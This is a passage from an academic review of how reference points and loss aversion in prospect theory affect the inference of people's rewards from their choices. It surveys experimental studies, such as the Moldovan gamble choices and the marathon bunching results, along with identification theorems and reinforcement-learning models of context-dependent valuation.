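Prospect bias was the exception to the first result, because no value of c made people with this bias more informative than rational people. Chan and colleagues don't dwell on the reason, but their formulas suggest one. A person with this bias plans perfectly for a different set of rewards, in which the logarithm shrinks the differences between large rewards. In a second environment, a five-by-five grid of ice, falling into a hole gave a reward of -10 and two other squares gave rewards between 0 and 4. For a rational person, the difference between rewards of 3 and 4 is 7 percent of the difference between the hole and the best reward. With c at 2.25, it is 3 percent. Such a person mostly tries to avoid the hole, and so behaves similarly whatever rewards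 the other two squares give.

This explanation depends on the reference point being zero. If the person instead takes a reward of 4 for granted, a reward of 3 becomes a small loss, where the curve is steepest, and the difference in utility between 3 and 4 grows to 26 percent of the distance from the hole. Every step across the ice also becomes a loss, which gives the person a reason to hurry. People with this reference point might well reveal more about their rewards than rational people do, but Chan and colleagues did not simulate this case, so this is a conjecture based on their formulas.

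The formulas also indicate which of their other results depend on the choice of zero. Adding a constant to every reward in these environments would not change the behaviour of the rational person or of people with six of the eight biases. It would change behaviour under prospect bias and under their formula for hyperbolic discounting, which divides by an amount that depends on the value of the future. The finding that a wrong human model can be worse than none therefore doesn't depend on the choice of zero, but the ranking of prospect bias probably does. The reassuring result about approximate models applies to an observer who has the wrong c, because the simulated people and the observer always shared the same zero. It may not hold for an observer who has the right c but the wrong zero.

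### How wrong the reference point can be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, for any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. But such a person is unlikely in real life, because the proof constructs them by changing the probabilities of precisely the actions that the observer happened to see.

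Under a further assumption called log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the real person's choice probabilities and the model's. Log-concavity roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Prospect theory can violate this assumption, because its curve for losses bends the opposite way from its curve for gains.

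Hong and colleagues checked the result with simulated people who misjudged the physics of a task, undervalued the future or were still learning. They also recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers moved the human model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. None of these tests involved loss aversion or a reference point.

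It would be easy to misread this result as saying that a model with a good fit has a small error. The divergence compares the person with the model when the model has the person's true values. In the 10 or 40 example, the logarithmic model fits perfectly. But with the person's true values (linear, with a λ of 2) and noise of σ = 1, a model with the wrong reference point makes quite different predictions for the same choice:

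| Assumed reference point | Predicted chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 20 (correct) | 50% |
| 19 | 62% |
| 15 | 92% |
| 0 | 99% |

Fixing the reference point at 19 does little harm. Fixing it at 0 makes the model so inaccurate that the bound gives no useful guarantee, and the fit looks good only because the curve's shape compensates for the error.

Errors that point in random directions may cancel out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that were wrong about which options a person had considered. A shopper may buy expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheap ones, and a robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packets. Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors do no harm on average, as long as each error and its mirror image are equally likely and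 the person would choose the same way in either case. Other errors were much worse, and in the extreme case the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

When a designer sets the reference point at zero, the errors aren't symmetric, so they don't cancel out. If most people count on getting something, a reference point of 0 is too low for nearly all of them, and collecting data on more people or more choices won't correct this error.

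### Loss aversion that changes with the stakes

A modeller who fixes the reference point usually still estimates λ. That makes sense if λ is a stable trait, so that an estimate from one set of choices can be used in another. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, argue that λ is not a stable trait.

In four experiments, people accepted or rejected a series of coin flips, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. Some people saw gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, while others saw the reverse or equal ranges. The third experiment, numbered 2, used $60 in place of $40. The first three experiments used hypothetical money and had between 323 and 401 people each, after exclusions. In the fourth, numbered 3, 82 people played one lottery for a tenth of the stated amounts. The table shows the median λ.

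| Experiment | Wider range of gains | Equal ranges | Wider range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1.79 | 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 1b | 1.59 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.28 | Not tested | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.93 |

Walasek and Stewart had predicted most of this from decision by sampling, a theory that people judge an amount by how it ranks among similar amounts they remember. If losses run up to $20 and gains up to $40, a loss of $10 ranks about as high among losses as a gain of $20 does among gains. People would then weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, and earlier researchers who used these ranges had found a λ of 1.93. On this view, people compare each gain or loss with many others of its kind, so a single reference point doesn't capture everything they use.

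André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, object that Walasek and Stewart estimated λ from different coin flips in different groups. If the model is even slightly wrong about how people choose, its error can differ between sets of flips and look like a difference in λ. When André and de Langhe used only the coin flips that every group had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

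In their reply, *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) accept that criticism but point to a simpler result. Groups that saw different ranges accepted the same coin flips at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. Walasek and colleagues concede that this could reflect a change in the tendency to reject any gamble rather than in sensitivity to losses. André and de Langhe had suggested telling these apart by checking how quickly rejections increase as the stakes rise, and that check showed no difference between the groups.

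Walasek and colleagues then question λ itself. They took a large set of risky choices from an earlier experiment, split it at random into halves, and estimated each person's λ from each half. People who ranked in the middle on one half could rank almost anywhere on the other. Random noise in people's answers explained only part of this, and the rest came from differences between the gambles in the two halves. They conclude that estimating λ from such choices is futile. In their rejoinder, *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data*, André and de Langhe (2021) maintain that a flawed experiment should be fixed and that the reply offers no new insight into where loss aversion comes from.

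Later work supports the idea that the range of gains and losses people see affects which gambles they accept, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Losing my loss aversion* reports that most people rejected coin flips with equal gains and losses after seeing a wide range of gains, and that most accepted them after seeing a wide range of losses. Another experiment found smaller effects and no reversal. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, found loss aversion at both small and large stakes, using a more complex method that separates it from diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting. However, they varied the size of the stakes, not how the range of gains compares with the range of losses.

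André and de Langhe are right that these experiments don't show a reversal of loss aversion. But both sides agree that a λ estimated from one set of gambles can't be compared with a λ from another. A modeller who measures λ in a laboratory, fixes the reference point at 0 and applies both to a robot's owner assumes that λ carries over from one setting to the other. The estimates would be unreliable even if 0 were the right reference point in both settings.

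### When a fixed reference point is good enough

The best argument for fixing the reference point comes from the same dispute. If λ is hard to recover from a few hundred choices, adding a free reference point for each person makes both harder to recover, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. The extra parameters will also fit noise, so the model can describe past choices better than one with a fixed reference point but predict new choices worse.

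A rough calculation shows that fixing the reference point is better than estimating it when the modeller's guess is good and there is little data per person. Suppose an estimate from a single choice is right on average but has a standard deviation of s, and the guess is off by b. After n choices, the estimate has an average squared error of s²/n, compared with b² for the guess. If s is 20 and b is 5, estimation becomes better after 16 choices. If b is only 1, it takes 400.

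Experience with more flexible models supports the same conclusion. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) had a program learn people's whole method of planning from their behaviour, so that nobody had to specify their biases. This could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But a program that can learn any method of planning has to use an approximate planner, and the resulting loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit. They recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything.

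Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted only one number, the rationality constant, which sets how noisy choices are. Fitting it to data improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases that the model left out, while assuming that people were more rational than they were could make the inferred rewards much worse. A reference point is also a single number, but it is harder to fit than the rationality constant if it moves from one choice to the next.

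A fixed reference point is a sound choice when an experiment makes the comparison obvious, for example by showing every outcome as money won or lost from the present balance. There is then little uncertainty about R, so little is lost by not inferring it. A fixed point is also sound when every outcome falls on the same side of any plausible reference point and the curve is nearly straight, because moving the point then adds almost the same amount to every option, and the amounts cancel. Even a wrong fixed point can be good enough for predicting more choices of the kind the modeller has already seen, as Kwon and colleagues showed with a robot arm.

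Fixing the reference point in advance is a poor choice when the modeller wants to learn what people value, or to apply the inferred values where the stakes, habits or reference point differ. These are the usual reasons for inferring a reward function, since a program that only had to repeat familiar behaviour could copy that behaviour.

One compromise between fixing the reference point and leaving it free is to allow a short list of candidates, such as the status quo, the best sure amount and the person's recent average. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove a related result about people who judge an AI system's behaviour without seeing all of it. A model of what these people believe can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity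 about values within the wider model. For reference points, this suggests that a list meets the first condition if it includes the right candidate. The second condition is harder to meet, because each added candidate is another way to explain the same behaviour, and without some assumptions no amount of behaviour can separate a person's values from their biases.

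## Estimating the reference point from choices between gambles

A short list of candidate reference points is useful only if we can tell the candidates apart from a person's choices. The most informative choices have outcomes that fall between two candidates. These outcomes are gains relative to one candidate and losses relative to the other, so loss aversion leads to different predictions. If every outcome lies above both candidates, the predictions differ only because the value function is curved, which is usually a weaker signal.

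Choices can also distinguish between candidate rules only if the rules place the reference point differently, and often they don't. For example, Abeler and colleagues took the students who stopped work at exactly their fixed payment as evidence that expectations set the reference point. Baillon and colleagues point out that the same data fit a rule in which people compare outcomes with the most they can get for sure. That rule also predicts stopping there, because a student whose earnings matched the fixed payment was certain to receive that amount from either envelope and could not guarantee more by working longer.

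### Six rules and one pair of gambles

Baillon and colleagues tested six reference point rules that need only the payoffs and probabilities on offer. Two gambles illustrate how the rules differ. Gamble A offers an even chance of $100 or nothing, and gamble B offers a 25 percent chance of $75 and a 75 percent chance of $25.

- **Status quo:** the reference point is 0, the person's position before either gamble pays out.
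- **Best sure amount (MaxMin):** the person takes the worst payoff of each gamble, here 0 and 25, and uses the higher one, 25.
- **Lower top prize (MinMax):** the person takes the best payoff of each gamble, here 100 and 75, and uses the lower one, 75.
- **Most likely payoff:** the reference point is 25, which has a 75 percent chance.
- **Expected value:** each gamble has its own average as a reference point, 50 for A and 37.50 for B.
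- **The gamble itself:** the person compares each payoff with every payoff the same gamble could have produced, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of early commitment.

Baillon and colleagues put all six rules into one model, in which the value of a gamble is

average payoff + prospect-theory value measured from the reference point

If the reference point is uncertain, the second term is an average over the possible reference points. The first term is consumption utility. Without it, a person who used each gamble as its own reference point would value any sure amount at 0, and so would be indifferent between $1 and $1,000. Since everything else in the formulas stays the same, the researchers can compare rules for setting the reference point without also comparing different kinds of value curve.

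The next table shows how loss averse a person would have to be to choose B under each rule. The calculation leaves out diminishing sensitivity, decision weights and noise.

| Rule | Reference point | When the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | Never |
| Best sure amount | 25 | λ above 3 |
| Lower top prize | 75 | Never |
| Most likely payoff | 25 | λ above 3 |
| Expected value | 50 for A, 37.50 for B | λ above 1.8 |
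| The gamble itself | Each gamble's own payoffs | λ above 1.8 |

Someone who chooses B might compare each gamble with itself and have a λ of 2, or use the best sure amount and have a λ of 4, so one choice isn't enough to identify both the rule and the degree of loss aversion. This pair also can't show whether the reference point is the best sure amount or the most likely payoff, because both are 25. In this simplified calculation, the last two rules give the same value to any gamble with two outcomes, so distinguishing them requires gambles with at least three outcomes.

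### Seventy choices in Moldova

To separate the rules, Baillon and colleagues used a computer search to find choices that duplicated one another as little as possible. Each choice offered two options with similar average payoffs, each with one to four possible outcomes. In one choice, the first option paid 224 lei with a 55 percent chance and 416 lei otherwise. The second paid 95, 352 or 480 lei, with chances of 25, 70 and 5 percent. The best sure amount is 224, the lower of the two top prizes is 416, the most likely payoff is 352, and the averages are about 310 and 294, so no two rules share a reference point.

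The participants were 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, who each made 70 choices in about half an hour. Everyone received 50 lei for taking part, and one person in three also played out one of their choices for real. Those people won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly wage, and two won about a full week's wage.

All the payoffs were positive, so nobody could leave with less than the 50 lei. A person who used the status quo as a reference point would therefore see only gains. Under each of the other rules, some positive payoffs would feel like losses.

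### Estimating a rule for each person

For each participant, Baillon and colleagues had to estimate a reference point rule and four numbers: the exponent of the value curve, λ, the strength of probability weighting and the amount of noise. Each participant made only seventy choices, which is not many for estimating all of this, especially since people gave the same answer only 69 percent of the time when a choice was repeated. Separate estimates for each person would have been unreliable, and a single set of estimates for everyone would have hidden the differences between people.

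They used a compromise called hierarchical Bayesian estimation, which estimates each person's values while also learning how those values vary across the group. It works as follows:

1. Take a possible rule and four possible numbers for one person. The model gives the probability of each choice the person made, and multiplying these probabilities shows how well that combination explains all 70 choices.
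2. Treat the participants as members of a population. Each of the four numbers follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an unknown centre and spread. Each rule has an unknown share of the population, and the six shares add up to 1.
3. Start with vague beliefs about those centres, spreads and shares, so that the data can easily change them.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update the beliefs about individuals and the population together.

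The last calculation has no simple formula, so a computer moves at random through possible combinations, spending more time on those that are more probable given the choices. Baillon and colleagues discarded the first 45,000 steps and kept the next 35,000. If a person was assigned the status quo rule in 80 percent of the kept steps, the estimated probability that they used it was 80 percent.

Weak evidence from many choices can add up. Suppose 30 percent of people use the best sure amount as their reference point and 20 percent use the gamble itself. The odds that a person uses the gamble rather than the sure amount are then 2 to 3. If that person makes ten choices that are each 1.2 times as likely when the gamble is the reference point, the odds are multiplied by 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and rise to about 4 to 1.

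The population estimates also make the individual estimates more stable. If a person answers erratically, the method moves that person's λ towards the group average instead of accepting an extreme value. The drawback is that it may make a person who really is unusual look more typical.

### How common each rule was

The table gives the estimated share of each rule in the population. The last column covers only the 107 people whom Baillon and colleagues could classify "sharply", meaning that one rule had a probability of at least 50 percent.

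| Rule | Estimated share | Median λ among people classified sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 30% | 1.51 |
| Best sure amount | 30% | 2.24 |
| The gamble itself | 20% | 2.23 |
| Lower top prize | 10% | 0.50 |
| Expected value | 6% | 2.44 |
| Most likely payoff | 1% | Nobody classified |

The first three shares each have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the data don't show which of the two leading rules is more common. Some of the sharp classifications are also uncertain. One participant counted as sharply classified with a probability of about 60 percent of using the gamble itself as the reference point and 25 percent of using the lower top prize.

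People who used the lower top prize as their reference point weighed gains twice as heavily as losses, while those who used the best sure amount weighed losses roughly twice as heavily as gains. The estimation started from the assumption that λ was unrelated to the reference-point rule, so this difference came from the choices. A modeller who gave everyone the same reference point would probably get many of these λ values wrong.

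The 1.51 in the status quo row means little. A person who sees no losses gives no information about loss aversion, so that figure reflects the population estimates and the chance that some of these people used another rule.

The status quo group may also include people with no reference point. Baillon and colleagues found that 12 of the 43 people in this group didn't distort probabilities, so expected utility describes their choices equally well. The 30 percent share is therefore better evidence that people in the group used none of the other five rules than that they compared payoffs with their present position.

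### How firm the shares are

Baillon and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other versions of the model. The status quo and the best sure amount remained the leading rules, with a combined share of 60 to 75 percent. The other shares varied more. When the researchers removed probability weighting from the two rules that give each gamble its own reference point, the share of the rule that uses the gamble itself fell from 20 to 10 percent, and the share of the best sure amount rose from 30 to 44 percent. Kőszegi and Rabin's original theory has no probability weighting, so the 20 percent figure describes a modified version.

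In another check, the researchers estimated the model from 69 of the 70 choices and predicted the one left out, repeating this for every choice. About 70 percent of the predictions were correct, which is roughly how often people gave the same answer when asked again. The model therefore predicted about as well as anyone could expect, but another model with different reference points might have done equally well.

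*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) reanalysed the same choices to test whether people were following a few simple rules of thumb, such as focusing on the largest contrast between payoffs. For 14 percent of people, the choices fitted such rules more closely than standard prospect theory could explain. With the six-rule model, that figure fell to 1.4 percent, or about two people. This supports the idea that reference points differ between people.

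The experiment is also a limited test of whether expectations set the reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of early commitment, people have time to get used to a risk, but the people in Moldova first saw each gamble just before choosing. Baillon and colleagues also left out the version in which the preferred option sets the reference point, because it is circular and so they could not estimate it.

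Their list leaves out personal goals and hopes, which they would have had to ask participants about, and reference points based on earlier choices. The smallest probability in the experiment was 5 percent, and people may pay less attention to the best sure amount when the worst payoff is extremely unlikely. All the participants came from one university. Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, tested a different list of reference points and also found that people differed in which one they used. The status quo was the most common, ahead of the earnings the experimenter told participants to expect and the average that other participants expected to earn.

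Baillon and colleagues suggest that experimenters who want a reference point of zero include an option whose worst outcome is zero in any choice with possible losses. The best sure amount is then also zero, so the two leading rules agree.

### Conditions that determine a reference point

Schmidt and Zank (2010), in *Endogenizing Prospect Theory’s Reference Point*, derive the reference point from a person's preferences between gambles, so the modeller doesn't have to decide beforehand which outcomes are gains. This also avoids the need for a list of candidate rules, which can't identify a reference point that none of the rules produces.

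Suppose that, for some person, raising one payoff in a bet from 100 to 125 exactly makes up for a disadvantage elsewhere in the bet, and raising it from 125 to 200 makes up for the same disadvantage. The two increases are equally valuable, but the second is three times as large. Suppose also that lowering the payoff from 100 to 75 is exactly as bad as lowering it from 75 to 0. This person becomes less sensitive in both directions away from 100, so 100 is the reference point. The numbers fit a value curve with an exponent of 0.5, and λ doesn't affect the calculation because each comparison stays on one side of 100.

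Schmidt and Zank's main condition, consistent diminishing sensitivity, requires each outcome to fit at least one of two patterns. Either each further increase from that outcome must be larger to add the same value, or each further decrease from it must be larger to be equally bad. An outcome's pattern must also be the same in every bet and for every event that could decide the payoff. Together with standard conditions, such as preferring more money to less, this implies prospect theory. If some outcomes fit the first pattern and others fit the second, exactly one outcome fits both, and that outcome is the reference point.

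The condition rules out a value curve that is straight on each side of the reference point, even if the person is strongly loss averse. It also rules out a curve with two peaks of sensitivity, such as one at an employee's present salary and another at a hoped-for raise. If all outcomes fit only the first pattern, the theory treats them all as gains and places the reference point at minus infinity.

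More seriously, the method assumes one stable set of preferences over final outcomes, and the reversal between Problems 11 and 12 contradicts this assumption. A modeller would have to repeat the procedure for each description of the problem and keep the person's reference point fixed during each run.

In a 2015 paper about choices from menus, Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella proposed another approach, in which an option that a person doesn't choose can act as the reference point. For example, a shopper may switch from a cheap phone to a better one when the shop adds a third phone that is clearly worse than the better one but not clearly worse than the cheap one. Their conditions rule out circular choices between pairs, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

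*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) includes an axiom that each lottery has a reference point among its own possible outcomes. This rules out a reference point that the lottery can't produce, such as a 10 percent raise when the only possible raises are 3 and 5 percent.

Without restrictions, reference points can explain almost any choice. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, prove this for consumers who choose bundles of goods at given prices. If the modeller can't predict the reference points from the data, some reference-dependent utility function fits any set of purchases. Even if the modeller can predict them, the same is true, with a minor exception, unless the modeller also assumes constant sensitivity, which means that a person's preferences change when an outcome turns from a gain into a loss, but not as it moves further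 from the reference point.

This is consistent with Schmidt and Zank's proof, which requires diminishing sensitivity, because the two proofs assume different data. Schmidt and Zank's modeller knows the person's preferences between all possible bets, all made from the same reference point. Blow and Crawford's modeller sees a limited number of purchases, and each may have a different reference point. Someone inferring a reward function from ordinary behaviour usually has data more like Blow and Crawford's.

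According to Blow and Crawford, Henry Farber estimated New York taxi drivers' daily income targets, but the estimates were unstable. Crawford and Meng later avoided this problem by using sample averages as proxies for the targets. When Blow and Crawford reanalysed Farber's drivers one by one, a reference-dependent model predicted better than the standard model for a significant fraction of them, but neither model was clearly better overall.

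### Finishing times that bunch together

Reference points can also visibly affect behaviour. Baillon and colleagues mention a study that found that marathon finishing times bunch just ahead of round numbers, which loss aversion can explain. Suppose a runner aims for four hours, and saving a minute is worth 2 units when behind the target but only 1 unit when ahead of it. If saving another minute at that pace takes effort equivalent to 1.5 units, the runner will speed up to reach four hours but not to beat it. All runners for whom that effort is between 1 and 2 units will finish in about four hours. If λ were 1 and the value curve were straight, there would be no such range, so finishing times would not bunch.

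Looking for bunching in outcomes can locate a reference point precisely without a list of rules. Rees-Jones and Wang (2022), in *An Approach to Testing Reference Points*, note that this method depends on disputed assumptions about loss aversion and needs very large samples. It works best for targets that many people share. If every runner had a different target, finishing times might show no bunching.

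A kink may have other causes. If finishing under four hours qualified a runner for another race, times would bunch just below four hours even without loss aversion. Schmidt and Zank chose not to use kinks partly because a person's utility function might have kinks of its own.

### Moving the payoffs and the reference point together

Rees-Jones and Wang developed a test that doesn't assume loss aversion or a particular value curve. If people judge a payoff by its distance from the reference point, raising every payoff and the reference point by $1 should not change their chance of choosing a gamble. The test does assume that consumption utility is close to a straight line over the amounts involved, which is reasonable for small stakes.

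In their experiment, 1,001 Americans each made 20 choices between a sure amount and a coin flip. A typical choice started from a sure $3.40 and a coin flip between $2.00 and $4.80, and the researchers shifted all three amounts up or down together, usually by less than 50 cents. They gave each person a random earnings goal and a random figure to imagine as other people's average earnings. One group saw the goal in large red type above every choice, another saw the average there, and a third saw neither again after the instructions.

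A proposed reference point has to pass both stages of a statistical test. The first stage checks whether the gap between the payoffs and the reference point predicts choices as well as the payoffs and the reference point do as separate variables. The second checks whether choices respond to the gap at all.

Only the goal passed, and only in the group that kept seeing it. All the other combinations failed at the second stage because the researchers detected no response to the gap. This is good evidence that a prominent goal can set the reference point. It is weaker evidence against average earnings as the reference point, because the researchers might have missed a small response and people only had to imagine belonging to the group with that average.

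The test works even if people differ in loss aversion or some have no reference point, but it can't determine the level of the reference point. If a goal of $4 passes the test, so does a reference point set 50 cents below the goal, because the two always move together.

It also has trouble with rules that set the reference point based on the payoffs. If someone's reference point is the best amount they can be sure of getting, adding $1 to every payoff raises the reference point by $1 too. The gap between each payoff and the reference point stays the same, so this person's choices look like those of someone with no reference point. If this rule is as common as the Moldovan study suggests, it could partly explain why Rees-Jones and Wang found so little response in the groups that didn't keep seeing a goal.

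Wang (2025), in *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence*, preregistered three further experiments with 1,400 people. In one, participants built up earnings over repeated investments, so Wang could test reference points that depend on past results, such as the starting balance. Wang reports support for such reference points in both the investment game and a reanalysis of taxi data.

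In another experiment, participants decided whether to do extra work for a better lottery. Theories of gain and loss predict that the effect of a higher reference point will cancel the effect of an equally higher payoff. The participants' choices responded to expectations, but Wang rejected this prediction. This complicates the evidence from Campos-Mercade and colleagues, because people may work harder when they expect more money without treating the expected amount as the line between gain and loss.

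### What each method can recover

| Method | Main assumption | What it can recover | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing rules (Baillon and colleagues) | The right rule is on the list | The probability of each rule for each person, and estimates of λ | Goals, past results and other unlisted reference points |
| Conditions on preferences (Schmidt and Zank) | Stable preferences with diminishing sensitivity | An exact reference point without a list | Reference points that move between choices |
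| Bunching | Loss aversion and a widely shared target | The location of the target | Private targets |
| Matching shifts (Rees-Jones and Wang) | Payoffs and the proposed reference point can vary independently | Whether the proposal moves the reference point | The point's exact level, and rules tied to the payoffs |

A designer could combine two of these methods to learn the reference point of the delivery robot's owner. The robot might announce a delivery time before each trip, and the designer would vary both the announced time and how long the available routes take. Suppose the owner's choices stay the same when three minutes are added to both the announced time and every route, but change when the minutes are added to only the announced time or only the routes. Then the announcement probably sets the reference point.

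The designer still wouldn't know whether the owner starts to feel a loss at the announced time or five minutes later. To find out, the designer could have the robot offer a choice between a route that is certain to arrive two minutes late and one that might arrive exactly on time or four minutes late. An owner who counts every minute after the announced time as a loss would see only losses, while an owner who allows five minutes' grace would see only gains. Diminishing sensitivity would lead the first owner to gamble and the second to take the certain delay. For a clearer answer, the designer could add routes with some delays shorter than five minutes and some longer, where loss aversion would affect one owner's choice more than the other's.

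## Learning the reference point from sequential behaviour

The designer in the last example could announce delivery times and change them. An observer usually has only a record of a sequence of choices, made by someone who was still learning what the options were worth. As the person's expectations change, the reference point may change with them. To infer it, the observer needs a model of how people learn and a way to use that model to work back from the choices to the expectations behind them.

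### Comparing outcomes with the average for their context

The simplest models of learning by trial and error give each option a value, Q, and correct it after every outcome. If an option yields an outcome r, its value becomes Q + α(r − Q), where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the value moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome.

Other models add a running average for the context, meaning a set of options that a person meets together, such as two routes through the same building. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives equations for this kind of model, which amount to

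V ← V + α₁(c − V)

Q ← Q + α₂[(r − V) − Q]

The reference point V is the running average of an outcome c. This c can be the outcome the person received, the average of that and the outcome the other option would have given, or the larger of the two. If the person can't see the other option's outcome, the model uses that option's current Q instead.

Suppose a person learns about two pairs of options, always sees both payoffs in a pair, and uses their average as c. The table shows where the values settle, in euros.

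| Option | Average payoff | Average for its pair (V) | Learned value (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of winning €1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25% chance of winning €1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 25% chance of losing €1 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of losing €1 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The better option in each pair is valued 0.50 higher than the other, just as it would be without a reference point, so subtracting V doesn't change choices within a pair. But it affects choices between options from different pairs so much that this person would choose a 25 percent chance of losing a euro over a 25 percent chance of winning one.

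Learning the reference point helps when most outcomes are bad. Someone who avoids a loss receives nothing, so a simple learner gets no reward for choosing well. But if the learned reference point, V, is −0.50, receiving nothing counts as a gain of 0.50.

### An experiment with wins and losses

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues tested whether people make such mistakes. In each of two learning sessions, 60 participants saw each of four pairs of unfamiliar symbols 20 times and tried to pick the better symbol. Choosing a symbol produced either nothing or the pair's fixed amount, which was a win or a loss of €1 or 10 cents. One symbol produced that amount 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Nobody told the participants that the pairs were fixed.

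Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a surprise test. They showed them every possible pair of the eight symbols from the last session and asked which symbol in each pair was worth more, with no feedback and no money at stake. The table shows how often participants chose each of four symbols, averaged over all its pairings.

| Symbol | Average payoff | Share of the time chosen |
|---|---|---|
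| 25% chance of winning €1 | 25 cents | 41% |
| 75% chance of winning 10 cents | 7.5 cents | 71% |
| 25% chance of winning 10 cents | 2.5 cents | 42% |
| 25% chance of losing 10 cents | −2.5 cents | 56% |

Participants chose the better 10-cent winner far more often than the worse €1 winner, which paid over three times as much on average. They also chose a symbol that lost money on average more often than one that made money. Both reversals also appeared when participants chose directly between the two symbols.

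To explain these choices, Bavard and colleagues combined a reference point with range adaptation, where people judge an outcome relative to the size of the outcomes in its context. Their model uses the first non-zero outcome in each context, rather than a running average, as a fixed measure of what is at stake. It divides every later outcome by the size of that first one, then adds 1 in contexts with losses. Winning €1, winning 10 cents and avoiding a loss of €1 all count as 1, and the worse outcome in each pair counts as 0. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier model that subtracted a context value but did not rescale outcomes.

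The best-fitting model was a weighted average of these relative outcomes and the actual amounts, with an average weight of 0.50 on each. Actual amounts predicted choices better in the first half of a session, and relative outcomes in the second half. The weight on relative outcomes was 0.34 in an experiment where participants saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and 0.58 in one where they also saw the other symbol's result half the time. Participants with a higher weight on relative outcomes did better in the 10-cent pairs but worse in the final test.

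The evidence for a reference point is stronger than the evidence for rescaling. Subtracting each pair's average, without rescaling, makes the better 10-cent winner (0.025) look more valuable than the worse €1 winner (−0.25). Rescaling helps explain why participants learned the 10-cent pairs almost as well as the €1 pairs, trailing by only 5 to 10 percentage points. But a model that gave €1 less than ten times the value of 10 cents fitted the learning sessions equally well, so an observer who had seen only those sessions could not have ruled it out. The model did worse in the final test, where it couldn't explain why participants preferred some losing symbols to winning ones.

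Participants also learned equally well from wins and losses. If losses had counted for more than wins, participants should have learned the losing pairs better. Bavard and colleagues note that loss aversion is often absent when people learn payoffs from experience instead of reading about them.

Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins proposed another explanation in a 2023 paper, *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. In their model, people set themselves a goal, such as getting the best available outcome, and reaching it is rewarding in addition to the money. The model explained choices at least as well as range adaptation across seven studies, which included earlier data and a new preregistered experiment.

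Range adaptation and a bonus for reaching a goal are hard to tell apart when each pair of options has only two possible outcomes, because the better outcome is both the top of the range and the obvious goal. With possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, range adaptation gives the 5 a value halfway between the others, while a person whose goal is the 10 gets no bonus for a 5. The distinction matters to an observer because a goal can stay the same when average outcomes change.

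### Expectations that serve as reference points

In another group of models, a learner compares each outcome with the current value of the option it came from, so no separate average is needed. After each action, the learner calculates the temporal-difference error

δ = r + g·M − Q

where g is the discount factor, M is the value of the best action available next, and Q is the value of the action just taken. The learner then passes δ through a value function v like the one in prospect theory and adjusts the expectation:

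Q ← Q + α·v(δ)

A loss-averse learner lowers an expectation more after a disappointment than they raise it after an equally large pleasant surprise. *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2021) cites a study by Yael Niv and colleagues in which a model of such a learner fitted brain-scan data better than one that treated gains and losses alike.

Beggs shows that, under fairly mild conditions, such expectations settle at the point where the average of v(δ) is zero. For an even chance of 0 or 4, with the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, that point is about 1.14. A payoff of 4 is then a gain of 2.86 and a payoff of 0 is a loss of 1.14, and the two balance because λ gives the loss more weight. Adding 3 to both payoffs raises the balance point by 3.

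This removes the problem of the designer's zero in the earlier choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4. The table compares the probability of choosing the sure reward when the modeller applies the value function to the reward itself and when they apply it to the temporal-difference error, with σ = 1 in both cases.

| Rewards | Value function applied to the reward | Value function applied to the error |
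|---|---|---|
| As written | 54% | 70% |
| Minus 4 | 42% | 70% |
| Minus 2 | 76% | 70% |

However, the model can't produce the reversal between Problems 11 and 12. It predicts that people will take the sure option in both, because a learner who expects losses no longer experiences an ordinary loss as a bad surprise. This is only weak evidence against it as a model of learning, because people in those problems read the amounts once and had no chance to get used to them, unlike a commuter who has driven the same road a hundred times.

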